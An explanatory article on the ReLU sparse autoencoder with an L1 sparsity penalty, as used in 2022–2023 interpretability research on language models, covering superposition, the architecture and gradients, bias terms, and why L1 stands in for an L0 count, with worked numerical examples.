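# The ReLU sparse autoencoder with an L1 sparsity penalty

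## What problem was the sparse autoencoder built to solve?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal computations. The version that several groups adopted in 2022 and 2023 has one wide hidden layer. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the hidden units' outputs.

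The autoencoder's input is an activation vector from a language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list. The activation vector, x, is the list for one token at one point in this computation. Its length depends on the model and the point chosen. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses vectors of 512 numbers from the MLP of a one-layer model. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the two small models studied, these vectors are 512 and 1,024 numbers long.

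### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Each number in an MLP's activation vector is the output of one neuron, so we can try to interpret the vector one neuron at a time. This sometimes works in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. For example, one of the 512 neurons in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we can infer very little from its activity about what the model has detected in the text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

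The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that the model represents as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The more strongly the property is present, the further the vector extends along that direction. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in all the features whose directions overlap with its own.

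Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour's direction and −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The positive ones remain as noise, which adds little error as long as few features are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer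 active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They add that methods like the sparse autoencoder can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, so the method's successes do not prove the hypothesis.

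Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence of superposition than they look. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two features, each on its own neuron. If the two feature directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and the space has enough dimensions for both. In a case like that, finding the right axes would be enough, and older techniques such as principal component analysis already search for new axes. But they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, which is too few if superposition is real.

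Bricken and colleagues also spent a good deal of time trying to build language models without this problem, including models in which only one neuron is active at a time. That removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they considered a single on–off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, its state identifies the next token a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three equally likely tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on the first *or* the second, its state always leaves two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. The group concluded that the decomposition would have to be done after training, without changing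 the model.

### The decomposition task

The task, then, is to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list:

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m, with every f_i ≥ 0 and most of them zero.

Here b is an offset and the d_i are directions of length 1. These are the same for every input, and only the amounts f_i change from token to token. The amounts cannot be negative, which fits the idea that a property of the text is either absent or present to some degree. The list of directions is overcomplete, meaning that m is larger than the number of dimensions. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 directions for 512 neurons, and their largest has 131,072.

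For example, an autoencoder for two-dimensional activations might have no offset and three directions 120 degrees apart: d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). If the activation vector is x = (1.7, 0.87) and the three hidden units output 2, 1 and 0, the weighted sum of the directions is 2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5, 0.87).

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | One hidden unit of the autoencoder; its output is f_i | The first latent has the value 2 |
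| Dictionary | The set of directions d_i, one for each latent | Three directions in a two-dimensional space |
| L0 | The number of latents that are not zero | 2 |
| L1 norm | The sum of the latents' absolute values | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Reconstruction error | The squared distance between x and the weighted sum | 0.2² = 0.04 |

Papers often call the latents "features" too. This is unfortunate because the name suggests that a given latent matches something the language model represents, and whether it does is what one wants to find out.

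The three directions in the example add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latents does not change the reconstruction. The values (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (12, 11, 10) are all non-negative and all produce the same point, (1.5, 0.87), so reconstruction alone cannot determine which to use. At a realistic size, with 4,096 unknown latents and 512 equations, the latents can vary in at least 3,584 dimensions without changing the sum, if we ignore the ban on negative values.

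In the example, asking for as few active latents as possible selects (2, 1, 0), the only solution with a zero, but this assumes that the sparsest solution is correct. If the model had represented all three features, at strengths 3, 2 and 1, that solution would be wrong. Shi and colleagues use the same three directions to show the extreme case, in which all three features are equally active and cancel exactly. No method can distinguish that state from one in which nothing is active.

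The approach therefore depends on features being rare, and there is some reason to think they are. Arabic script accounts for only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data used by Bricken and colleagues, so a feature for it would be inactive on almost all of them. The researchers acknowledge that the general claim rests on a long-standing hunch about natural data and on the limited set of examples found in language models. If the claim holds, the mathematics of compressed sensing applies. Its central result is that one can often recover a long vector from a much shorter one if the long vector is mostly zeros.

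Standard compressed sensing assumes the dictionary is known. Here the dictionary is also unknown, which allows further bad solutions. A dictionary made of the neuron axes and their negatives can reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with non-negative latents, but those latents simply repeat the neurons. A dictionary with one direction for every activation vector in the data also gives perfect reconstruction, with an L0 of 1, but it is a copy of the dataset. Shi and colleagues point out that, in general, accurate reconstruction cannot by itself show that the directions are the right ones. Researchers look for a dictionary that is far smaller than the data but still needs few latents per token.

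### From image patches to language models

The idea is much older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the vision researchers Olshausen and Field proposed writing small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. They minimised the squared error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. One of the penalties they tried was the absolute value, which is the L1 penalty. The learned patterns were small oriented edges at various scales, much like what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their method allowed for more patterns than dimensions, known as the overcomplete case, although the run they published used 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels. They studied the overcomplete case in a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Others later applied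 sparse coding to word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, and in 2021 to the residual stream of a transformer.

In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* named an existing technique, dictionary learning, as one way to undo superposition. Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They were mildly surprised to find that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the directions they had planted in artificial data, but their first results on a small six-layer language model were harder to interpret. Two groups then scaled up the method in parallel. Cunningham and colleagues, who built directly on the Conjecture report, released their paper in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published theirs on 4 October.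 Both groups judged the resulting latents easier to interpret than neurons. The Anthropic group credited the Conjecture team with singling out the sparse autoencoder while they themselves were still considering it as one of several options.

### Why an autoencoder and not a better algorithm

An autoencoder is a fairly crude tool for this job. Olshausen and Field solved a new optimisation problem for each image to find its coefficients, and most classical dictionary learning works the same way. An autoencoder instead learns one fixed function, a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, and applies it to every input, so its latents only approximate what optimising for each input would find. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods, then chose this "weak" one for two reasons.

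One was scale. A large model trained on varied text may represent a great many rare features, and a dictionary can only learn those that occur in its training data. The Anthropic group used 8 billion activation vectors. Barez and colleagues single out running an optimiser separately on each vector as impractical for modern language models, while an autoencoder needs a single pass.

The other reason is that too strong a method might find structure that is present in the activations but that the model itself cannot read. Finding the sparsest exact solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and a language model is certainly not doing it between one layer and the next. The autoencoder's encoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly what the model can.

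How much a reader can extract depends heavily on the reader's form. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two on–off features are stored in a single number, the first minus the second. Applying a ReLU to that number returns the first feature, and applying a ReLU to its negative returns the second, with errors only when both features are on. If each feature is independently on 5% of the time, this ReLU reader accounts for about 95% of the variance in each. The best linear reader accounts for only half, however rare the features are.

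Bricken and colleagues raised the concern about strength but had not measured it. The concern also fits their one-layer model better than a deep one, where several later layers together might extract what no single layer could.

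## How does the 2023 design compute and learn?

Bricken and colleagues built their autoencoder from two matrices and two lists of constants (biases). Training adjusts all four, and afterward they stay the same for every token.

### From activation vector to latents and back

Call the length of the activation vector n and the number of latents m. The autoencoder processes a vector x in five steps:

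1. Subtract the decoder bias: x̄ = x − b_d.
2. Multiply by the encoder matrix and add the encoder bias: z = W_e x̄ + b_e.
3. Replace negative numbers with zero: f = ReLU(z). These are the latents.
4. Multiply by the decoder matrix, which gives the weighted sum of directions: W_d f = f_1 d_1 + … + f_m d_m.
5. Add the decoder bias back: x̂ = W_d f + b_d. This is the reconstruction.

| Symbol | Role | Shape | Size with 4,096 latents |
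|---|---|---|---|
| x, x̄, x̂ | Activation vector, centred vector, reconstruction | n | 512 |
| W_e | Encoder matrix | m × n | 4,096 × 512 |
| b_e | Encoder bias | m | 4,096 |
| f | Latents | m | 4,096 |
| W_d | Decoder matrix | n × m | 512 × 4,096 |
| b_d | Decoder bias, used at both ends | n | 512 |

That comes to about 4.2 million learned numbers, nearly all of them in the two matrices. The largest dictionary in the study, with 131,072 latents, needs about 134 million. The group estimated that a dictionary with 100 latents per neuron would need 20 billion for an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons.

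Each latent has one row in the encoder matrix and one column in the decoder matrix. The row determines how strongly the latent responds to a given vector, and the column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication and Commentary* (2023), which repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, calls the row a "detection" direction and the column a "representation" direction. One direction could serve both purposes if all the dictionary directions were at right angles. An overcomplete dictionary has too many directions for that, so the best direction for detecting a feature may differ from the one that represents it.

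A made-up autoencoder with two dimensions and three latents is small enough to work through by hand. Let the activation vector be x = (3, 2) and the decoder bias b_d = (0.6, −0.2). Subtracting gives x̄ = (2.4, 2.2). To get each latent, multiply the entries of its encoder row by the matching entries of x̄, add them up, add the encoder bias and apply the ReLU:

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Before the ReLU | Value f_i | Decoder direction d_i |
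|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | −0.3 | 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.2 | 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.1 | −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3 | 0 | (0, 1) |

The weighted sum of directions is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Adding the decoder bias back gives x̂ = (2.8, 1.4), so the reconstruction differs from x by (0.2, 0.6).

### The loss, and what λ means in it

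For one activation vector, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m),

and training tries to minimise its average over the data. The L1 penalty is a plain sum here because no latent is negative. With λ = 0.8, the example has a reconstruction error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 and a penalty of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, for a total loss of 2.8. Every decoder column has to keep a length of 1, since otherwise longer columns and smaller latents would give the same reconstruction at a lower penalty.

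This is the formula that Bricken and colleagues printed, and it adds up the squared errors of all n dimensions. But their text just below it describes the error as a mean over the elements of the vector, with only the penalty as a sum. The difference is easy to miss and quite large. Dividing the error by n gives

‖x − x̂‖²/n + λ(f_1 + … + f_m) = (1/n) × [‖x − x̂‖² + nλ(f_1 + … + f_m)].

Averaging the error has the same effect as multiplying λ by n, because the overall factor of 1/n does not change which solution is best. If the text correctly describes what the group ran, using one of their coefficients in the printed formula makes the penalty 512 times too weak.

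Other papers scale the error differently, so a value of λ means little without its formula. Wright and Sharkey's *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) explicitly divides the error by the number of dimensions. Its coefficient of 0.002, for vectors of 512 numbers, corresponds to a λ of about 1.02 with the summed error. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, put a factor of ½ in front of the summed error, so their coefficient has to be doubled to match.

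### When a latent grows

The autoencoder learns by gradient descent. Each training step computes how fast the loss changes as each learned number increases (the gradient), then moves that number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose an active latent rises by a tiny amount ε. The reconstruction moves by ε d_i, and the remaining error shrinks from x − x̂ to x − x̂ − ε d_i, or grows if d_i points the wrong way. Its squared length changes by −2ε d_i·(x − x̂), plus a term in ε² that is too small to matter. The penalty rises by λε. Adding the two changes and dividing by ε gives

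dL/df_i = −2 d_i·(x − x̂) + λ.

Since d_i has length 1, the product d_i·(x − x̂) is how far the remaining error extends along the latent's direction. The latent grows if that distance is more than λ/2 and shrinks if it is less. It therefore grows only while doing so lowers the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the penalty, and it stops with an error of λ/2 still left along its direction.

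In the example, the threshold λ/2 is 0.4. The remaining error, (0.2, 0.6), extends 0.2 along d_1 and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.6 along d_2. Raising either latent would make the reconstruction more accurate, but the error exceeds the threshold only along d_2. The gradient is +0.4 for the first latent, which therefore shrinks, and −0.4 for the second, which grows. If we average the squared error over the two dimensions and keep λ at 0.8, the threshold doubles to 0.8 and both latents shrink.

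Under the same rule, summing or averaging the error makes a large difference for Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper also prints a sum. Taken literally, their coefficient of 0.00086 would let a latent grow until the error along its direction fell to 0.00043. If their code averaged the error over 512 dimensions, the latent would stop growing when that error reached 0.22.

### From the latents to the weights

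Gradient descent changes the latents by changing the weights that produce them. For an active latent, the gradient for the encoder bias is dL/df_i, and the gradient for the encoder row is dL/df_i times x̄. In the example, one step on the encoder with a step size of 0.01 changes the second row from (0, 1) to about (0.01, 1.009) and its bias from −0.2 to −0.196. This raises the second latent to 2.05. The same step lowers the first latent to 0.95, and the loss drops from 2.80 to 2.76.

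The decoder learns at the same time. The gradient for column d_i is −2f_i(x − x̂), so each active column turns towards the reconstruction error, x − x̂, and the columns of strongly active latents turn fastest. These updates fit the directions to the data, although the loss has no term for what the directions mean.

If the latents in the example could take any non-negative values, with the dictionary fixed, the loss would be lowest at (0.5, 2.5, 0), where the error extends exactly 0.4 along each of the first two latents' directions. The reconstruction error there is 0.2 and the loss is 2.6. Statisticians call this kind of problem the LASSO: fitting data with a weighted sum while applying an L1 penalty to the weights. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the encoder as a one-pass approximation to the LASSO solution, and in the example its loss is 0.2 higher than that solution's.

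More training on this one vector would close the gap, but the encoder uses the same weights for the whole dataset. A change that corrects the second latent here also changes its value on every other vector that activates it. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that finding the best latents gets harder as dictionary directions get closer together, because a small change in the input can then change those latents a lot. A single matrix followed by a ReLU is poorly suited to reproducing such abrupt changes. Deeper encoders that imitate the steps of a LASSO solver exist, but Chaudhry and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding at the scale of large language models.

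### Why an inactive latent learns nothing

The gradient formula above applies only to active latents. In the example, the third latent gets no gradient, even though raising it from zero would lower the loss as fast as raising the second, because the remaining error extends 0.6 along its direction, (0, 1). Its value before the ReLU is −0.3, so a slight change to its encoder row or bias would still leave its output at zero, and neither gets a gradient. Its decoder column gets none either, because that gradient is proportional to f_3, which is zero.

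The missing gradient is harmless here because the LASSO solution also leaves the third latent at zero, but the latent would get no gradient even if it were badly needed. This usually matters little, since a latent that is inactive on one token can get a gradient from another. A latent that is inactive on every token, however, never gets one. Conjecture had already described this problem in its interim report, and Bricken and colleagues reset such latents several times during training.

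It also means that a rare latent learns slowly. Bricken and colleagues report that their latents are typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. They used a batch of 8,192 vectors for each training step, so a latent active on one token in a thousand is active about eight times per batch, while one active on one in a million appears in fewer than one batch in a hundred. Over a million steps, the rarer latent still has about 8,000 occasions to learn. With 50 million vectors, the most in Cunningham and colleagues' usual range, it would be active about 50 times per pass through the data.

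The Anthropic group also had the subjective impression that more data made the latents "sharper" and easier to interpret.

### What the ReLU and the biases contribute

Without the ReLU, each latent would be a linear function of the activation vector, possibly plus a constant. It could be negative, and it would be exactly zero only on a hyperplane in the input space. The ReLU makes the latent zero everywhere on one side of that hyperplane, so exact zeros are easy to produce and no latent is ever negative.

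The encoder bias determines where the slice lies, so it acts as a threshold. In the example, the second latent is active only when its encoder row gives a reading above 0.2. A negative bias helps counter the interference that superposition causes. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, a feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. If the encoder rows are the feature directions themselves, biases of −0.31 keep the two neighbouring latents at zero.

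But the bias also subtracts 0.31 from the latent that *should* be active, reducing it to 0.69. Longer encoder rows can compensate, but only at one feature strength. If the rows are multiplied by 1.45 and the biases are set to −0.45, a feature of strength 1 gives a latent of 1 and leaves its neighbours at 0. At strength 2, the latent is 2.45 and each neighbour is 0.45. A ReLU encoder must use the same row and bias to determine both whether a latent is active and how active it is.

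Training also adjusts each latent's threshold. When a latent is active but the remaining error has a component of less than λ/2 along its decoder direction, gradient descent lowers the latent's encoder bias. The latent then needs a larger dot product between the input and its encoder weights to become active.

The decoder bias removes whatever is constant across the data. Bricken and colleagues collected their vectors after the MLP's ReLU, so no entry is negative, and every neuron that is ever active has an average above zero. The decoder bias can supply this constant part without incurring the L1 penalty. Without the bias, some latents would have to be active on nearly every token to supply it, and they would be penalized each time.

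Adding b_d to the output is clearly useful, then, but the case for subtracting it from the input is less obvious. Expanding the encoder formula gives

W_e(x − b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d).

Subtracting b_d from the encoder's input, a step known as the pre-encoder bias, affects where training starts and how it proceeds, but not what the autoencoder can represent. An encoder without the subtraction computes exactly the same latents if its bias is b_e − W_e b_d. Bricken and colleagues initialised b_d to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, so the encoder works with roughly centred inputs from the first step.

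"Towards Monosemanticity" supports the learned bias with evidence from toy problems with a built-in offset. The autoencoder did not behave as expected on these problems until it had a learned bias at both its input and its output. The paper states that no rigorous ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) were run for this or the other modifications, partly because the modifications interact.

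The February instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later described a side effect of subtracting b_d. Some neurons are only weakly active over the whole dataset and hardly vary, so the subtraction leaves a nearly constant, nonzero input. An encoder row can put a weight of the opposite sign on that input, which acts as an additional negative bias. When the gradient pushes a latent down, it therefore changes these weights as well as lowering the encoder bias. The team used this to explain why Nanda had found many very rare latents with almost identical encoder rows.

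By April 2024, the team's standard recipe had dropped the subtraction. In that month's instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the encoder takes x directly, both biases start at zero, and the decoder bias appears only at the output. This loses nothing in principle, given the algebra above. The new recipe reached lower losses than the old one, but it also changed several other things, and the team had not tested every change separately.

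### The two recipes of 2023

Both 2023 designs closely resemble the autoencoder in Conjecture's report, which had separate encoder and decoder matrices, an encoder bias and no decoder bias. Bricken and colleagues kept the separate matrices and added the bias at both ends. Cunningham and colleagues went the other way and tied the weights, using a single matrix M as the encoder and its transpose as the decoder:

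f = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀf.

There is no decoder bias. The rows of M have a fixed length of 1, so they cannot compensate for a negative bias in the way described above. The rule about λ/2 is the same, but each row gets two gradients, one from its use in detecting and one from its use in reconstructing.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer transformer |
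| Activation vector | Residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers | MLP layer, 512 numbers |
| Weights | Tied | Separate |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder, plus one shared by input and output |
| Latents | 0.5 to 8 times the vector's length | 512 to 131,072 (1 to 256 times) |
| L1 coefficient | 0.00086 in the main comparison | Varied between runs |
| Training vectors | Usually 5 to 50 million | About 8 billion |
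| Passes over the data | Usually 1 to 3 | 1 |

Pythia is a family of openly available language models, and the numbers in the names are parameter counts in millions. Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with twice as many latents as activation dimensions for their main comparison of interpretability, and trained them for ten passes over the training data.

The largest practical difference is the amount of data. Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million pieces of text and kept the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, 10 billion in total. They shuffled the vectors so that each batch would mix many texts. They then trained for one million steps of 8,192 vectors and never reused a vector, which they considered important. Cunningham and colleagues' typical training set was at least 160 times smaller, and a run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

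Both groups used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that scales the steps for each parameter according to its recent gradients. Cunningham and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the overall size of the steps, to 0.001. Bricken and colleagues tried several rates and found that lower ones, given enough steps, led to a lower loss and more latents that looked real.

Cunningham and colleagues' recipe was mainly suited to the residual stream. On MLP layers it found many latents that were easier to interpret than neurons, but often so few latents stayed active that the working dictionary was no longer overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues obtained overcomplete dictionaries from an MLP layer. They used separate encoder and decoder weights, an extra bias, a procedure for resetting dead latents, far more data and a much smaller language model, so it is unclear from this comparison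 which of these made the difference.

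## Why penalise the L1 norm instead of counting active latents?

The obvious loss for keeping few latents active is the reconstruction error plus λ times L0. The 2023 designs use the L1 norm instead, which can change which solution has the lowest loss.

### The trouble with counting

A dictionary with directions d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8) and no offset can reconstruct the activation vector x = (0.9, 1.2) exactly with many different codes, where a code is a full list of latent values. The code (0, 0, 1.5) uses one latent, since x is 1.5 times d_3, and the code (0.9, 1.2, 0) uses two. These two codes are the ends of a line segment of exact solutions, (0.9 − 0.6t, 1.2 − 0.8t, t) for t from 0 to 1.5.

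L0 is 2 at the start of this line, 1 at the end, and 3 everywhere in between. At t = 1, moving to 0.99 or 1.01 leaves the count at 3, so the derivative is zero and doesn't indicate that a better code lies at one end. In general, L0 stays constant until a latent reaches or leaves zero, where it jumps and has no derivative. An autoencoder trained by plain gradient descent with an L0 penalty would therefore learn only from the reconstruction error.

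*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a successor design, the JumpReLU autoencoder, that trains on L0 by replacing the missing gradient with an artificial one. The 2023 groups did not use an artificial gradient.

Searching for the best set of latents is no easier. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes the brute-force method, which tries every small subset of directions and checks whether it can reproduce x. With 4,096 latents, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ subsets of size ten. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for every dictionary.

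### What L1 keeps of the count

Along the same line of solutions, the L1 norm is 2.1 − 0.4t. It falls at a constant rate all the way to the one-latent code, so a method that follows the slope ends up there. The squared L2 norm, the sum of the squared latents, behaves quite differently:

| Code | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.2, 0) | 2 | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| (0.45, 0.6, 0.75) | 3 | 1.8 | 1.125 |
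| (0, 0, 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The code with the smallest L2 norm uses all three latents, and the two sparser codes tie for the largest. Squaring penalises one large value more than several small ones with the same sum. A single latent at 1 gives a squared penalty of 1, but two latents at 0.5 give a total of only 0.5. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, so spreading the same activity over more latents doesn't reduce it.

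A more formal argument also supports L1 as the substitute for the count. When every latent is between 0 and 1, L1 is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count, which mathematicians call the count's convex envelope. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and a convex loss has no false minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. For a single latent, the count is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else. A convex function that never exceeds the count is at most 0 when the latent is 0 and at most 1 when the latent is 1, so in between it cannot rise above the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The height of that line is the latent's own value, which is its L1 penalty. The argument extends to any number of latents because any set of values between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of points where each latent is 0 or 1, and L1 equals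 the count at those points. If latents can be negative, the same reasoning applies when each is between -1 and 1.

Bruckstein and colleagues call L1 the "best convex approximant" of L0 and compare it with other penalties of the form Σ|f_i|^p. Powers below 1 come closer to a count, but the resulting problem is not convex and is very hard to solve in general. Powers above 1 make the penalty convex but flat at zero, so p = 1 is the only power that gives both convexity and a nonzero slope there.

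The convex envelope of L0 depends on the bounds placed on the latents, but an autoencoder's latents have no fixed upper limit. A latent at 5 adds five times as much to the L1 penalty as a latent at 1, even though each adds one to L0. A latent at 0.01 also adds one to L0, but adds almost nothing to the L1 penalty. L1 therefore penalises total activity, and whether it also keeps the number of active latents low depends on the dictionary.

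### Soft thresholding

For a fixed dictionary, finding the best latents under an L1 penalty is again the LASSO problem. Robert Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996) introduced the name, which stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Basis pursuit, a closely related method from signal processing, minimises the L1 norm among codes that reconstruct the input exactly. The search along the line above was a basis pursuit problem. Linear programming can solve such problems, and the LASSO approaches basis pursuit as λ goes to zero.

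When the directions are at right angles, the LASSO has a solution that one can write down. Let a_i = d_i·x be the reading of x along direction i. The squared error then splits into a part that no latent can affect plus the sum of (a_i − f_i)², so each latent has its own small problem: minimise

(a_i − f_i)² + λf_i, with f_i ≥ 0.

An active latent stops growing with an error of λ/2 left along its direction, so it settles at f_i = a_i − λ/2. If the reading is below λ/2, the best allowed choice is zero. Altogether,

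f_i = ReLU(a_i − λ/2).

This operation, called soft thresholding, subtracts a fixed amount and sets any negative result to zero. The encoder computes exactly this if its row is d_i and its bias is −λ/2. So when the directions are perpendicular, the one-step ReLU encoder could reach the LASSO solution for every input.

Replacing λf_i by λf_i² gives f_i = a_i/(1 + λ), which is never zero for a positive reading. Replacing it by a fixed charge of λ for any non-zero latent gives a third rule, which keeps the reading unchanged if a_i² is above λ and drops it otherwise. With λ = 0.8 the three rules compare as follows:

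| Reading a_i | L1 penalty | Squared L2 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 2.78 | 5 |

The L1 and L2 penalties affect weak latents differently because their slopes differ. The L1 penalty has slope λ whether a latent's value is 5 or 0.001, so it can push a weak latent all the way to zero. The L2 penalty has slope 2λf_i, which shrinks with the latent. The ReLU can still output exact zeros under an L2 penalty, but the penalty pushes a latent less as its value approaches zero.

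The L1 penalty's constant gradient also reduces every latent that stays active by λ/2, whereas an L0 penalty would leave its value unchanged. A later section covers how large this shrinkage is in real autoencoders.

### L1 as an assumption about the data

The penalty also has a statistical reading, which Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, a review of methods for learning features from data, set out for sparse coding. Suppose that x is a weighted sum of the directions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each dimension. Suppose also that, before we see x, each latent has a probability density proportional to exp(−β|f_i|). This is a Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak at zero. The most probable code given x is then the one that minimises

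‖x − W_d f‖²/(2σ²) + β(|f_1| + … + |f_m|).

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the LASSO with λ = 2σ²β, so λ should be larger when the data are noisier or the latents are typically smaller. A Gaussian prior on the latents, as used in probabilistic principal component analysis, leads to the squared L2 penalty in the same way.

The Laplace prior does not describe language-model features well. For non-negative latents it becomes an exponential distribution, under which only 1% of values lie below a hundredth of the average. A feature for Arabic script is absent from almost every token, so almost all of its values should be zero. The exact zeros come from picking the single most probable code, and averaging over all plausible codes would produce none. Bengio and colleagues also warn that other Bayesian readings fit the same training objective. They describe spike-and-slab sparse coding, which suits such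 features better because one variable determines whether a feature is present and another determines how strongly.

When they wrote their review, L1 was not an established choice for autoencoders. They thought it "would seem the most natural" penalty because of its use in sparse coding, but found it in few papers on sparse autoencoders. Some researchers penalised the hidden units' biases. Others used log(1 + f_i²), or pushed each unit's average activity over a batch towards a target such as 0.05. That last penalty controls how active a unit is across many inputs, whereas L1 applies to each input separately. The review found no clear comparison between the options.

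### When the smallest L1 norm gives the sparsest code

In the example with three directions, minimising L1 found the one-latent code. A theorem due to Donoho and Elad gives a condition under which this has to happen. It depends on the coherence of the dictionary, μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. In the form that Bruckstein and colleagues give, if some code reconstructs x exactly with fewer than

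½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero latents, then it is the only sparsest code and also the only code with the smallest L1 norm.

To prove the theorem, suppose a second code also reconstructs x, and let e_i be the change in latent i between the two codes. The changes must cancel, so e_1 d_1 + … + e_m d_m = 0. Taking the dot product with d_i shows that |e_i| is at most μ times the sum of all the other |e_j|, so no single latent can account for more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the total change. Now let the first code have k active latents. The other latents start at zero, so any change to them adds to the L1 norm. For the second code's L1 norm to be no larger than the first's, at least half of the total change must therefore fall on the k active latents. Their share is at most kμ/(1 + μ), so k must be at least ½(1 + 1/μ). If k is smaller than that, every alternative code has a larger L1 norm. Requiring non-negative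 latents only rules out some alternative codes, so the theorem also applies to the autoencoder.

The three-direction dictionary has μ = 0.8, the cosine between d_2 and d_3. The limit on active latents is therefore 1.125, so the theorem guarantees recovery only for codes with a single active latent.

The guarantee is weak for a realistic dictionary. The coherence of m directions in n dimensions is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.041, so the theorem covers at most 12 active latents, even if the directions are spread out as evenly as geometry allows.

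Trained dictionaries are far from meeting this condition. Chaudhry and colleagues measured coherences between 0.94 and 0.99 in autoencoders with 4,096 latents trained on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. One of their two designs keeps only the k largest latents and the other uses a modified penalty, so a plain L1 autoencoder may differ somewhat. But at any coherence in that range, the theorem covers only one active latent.

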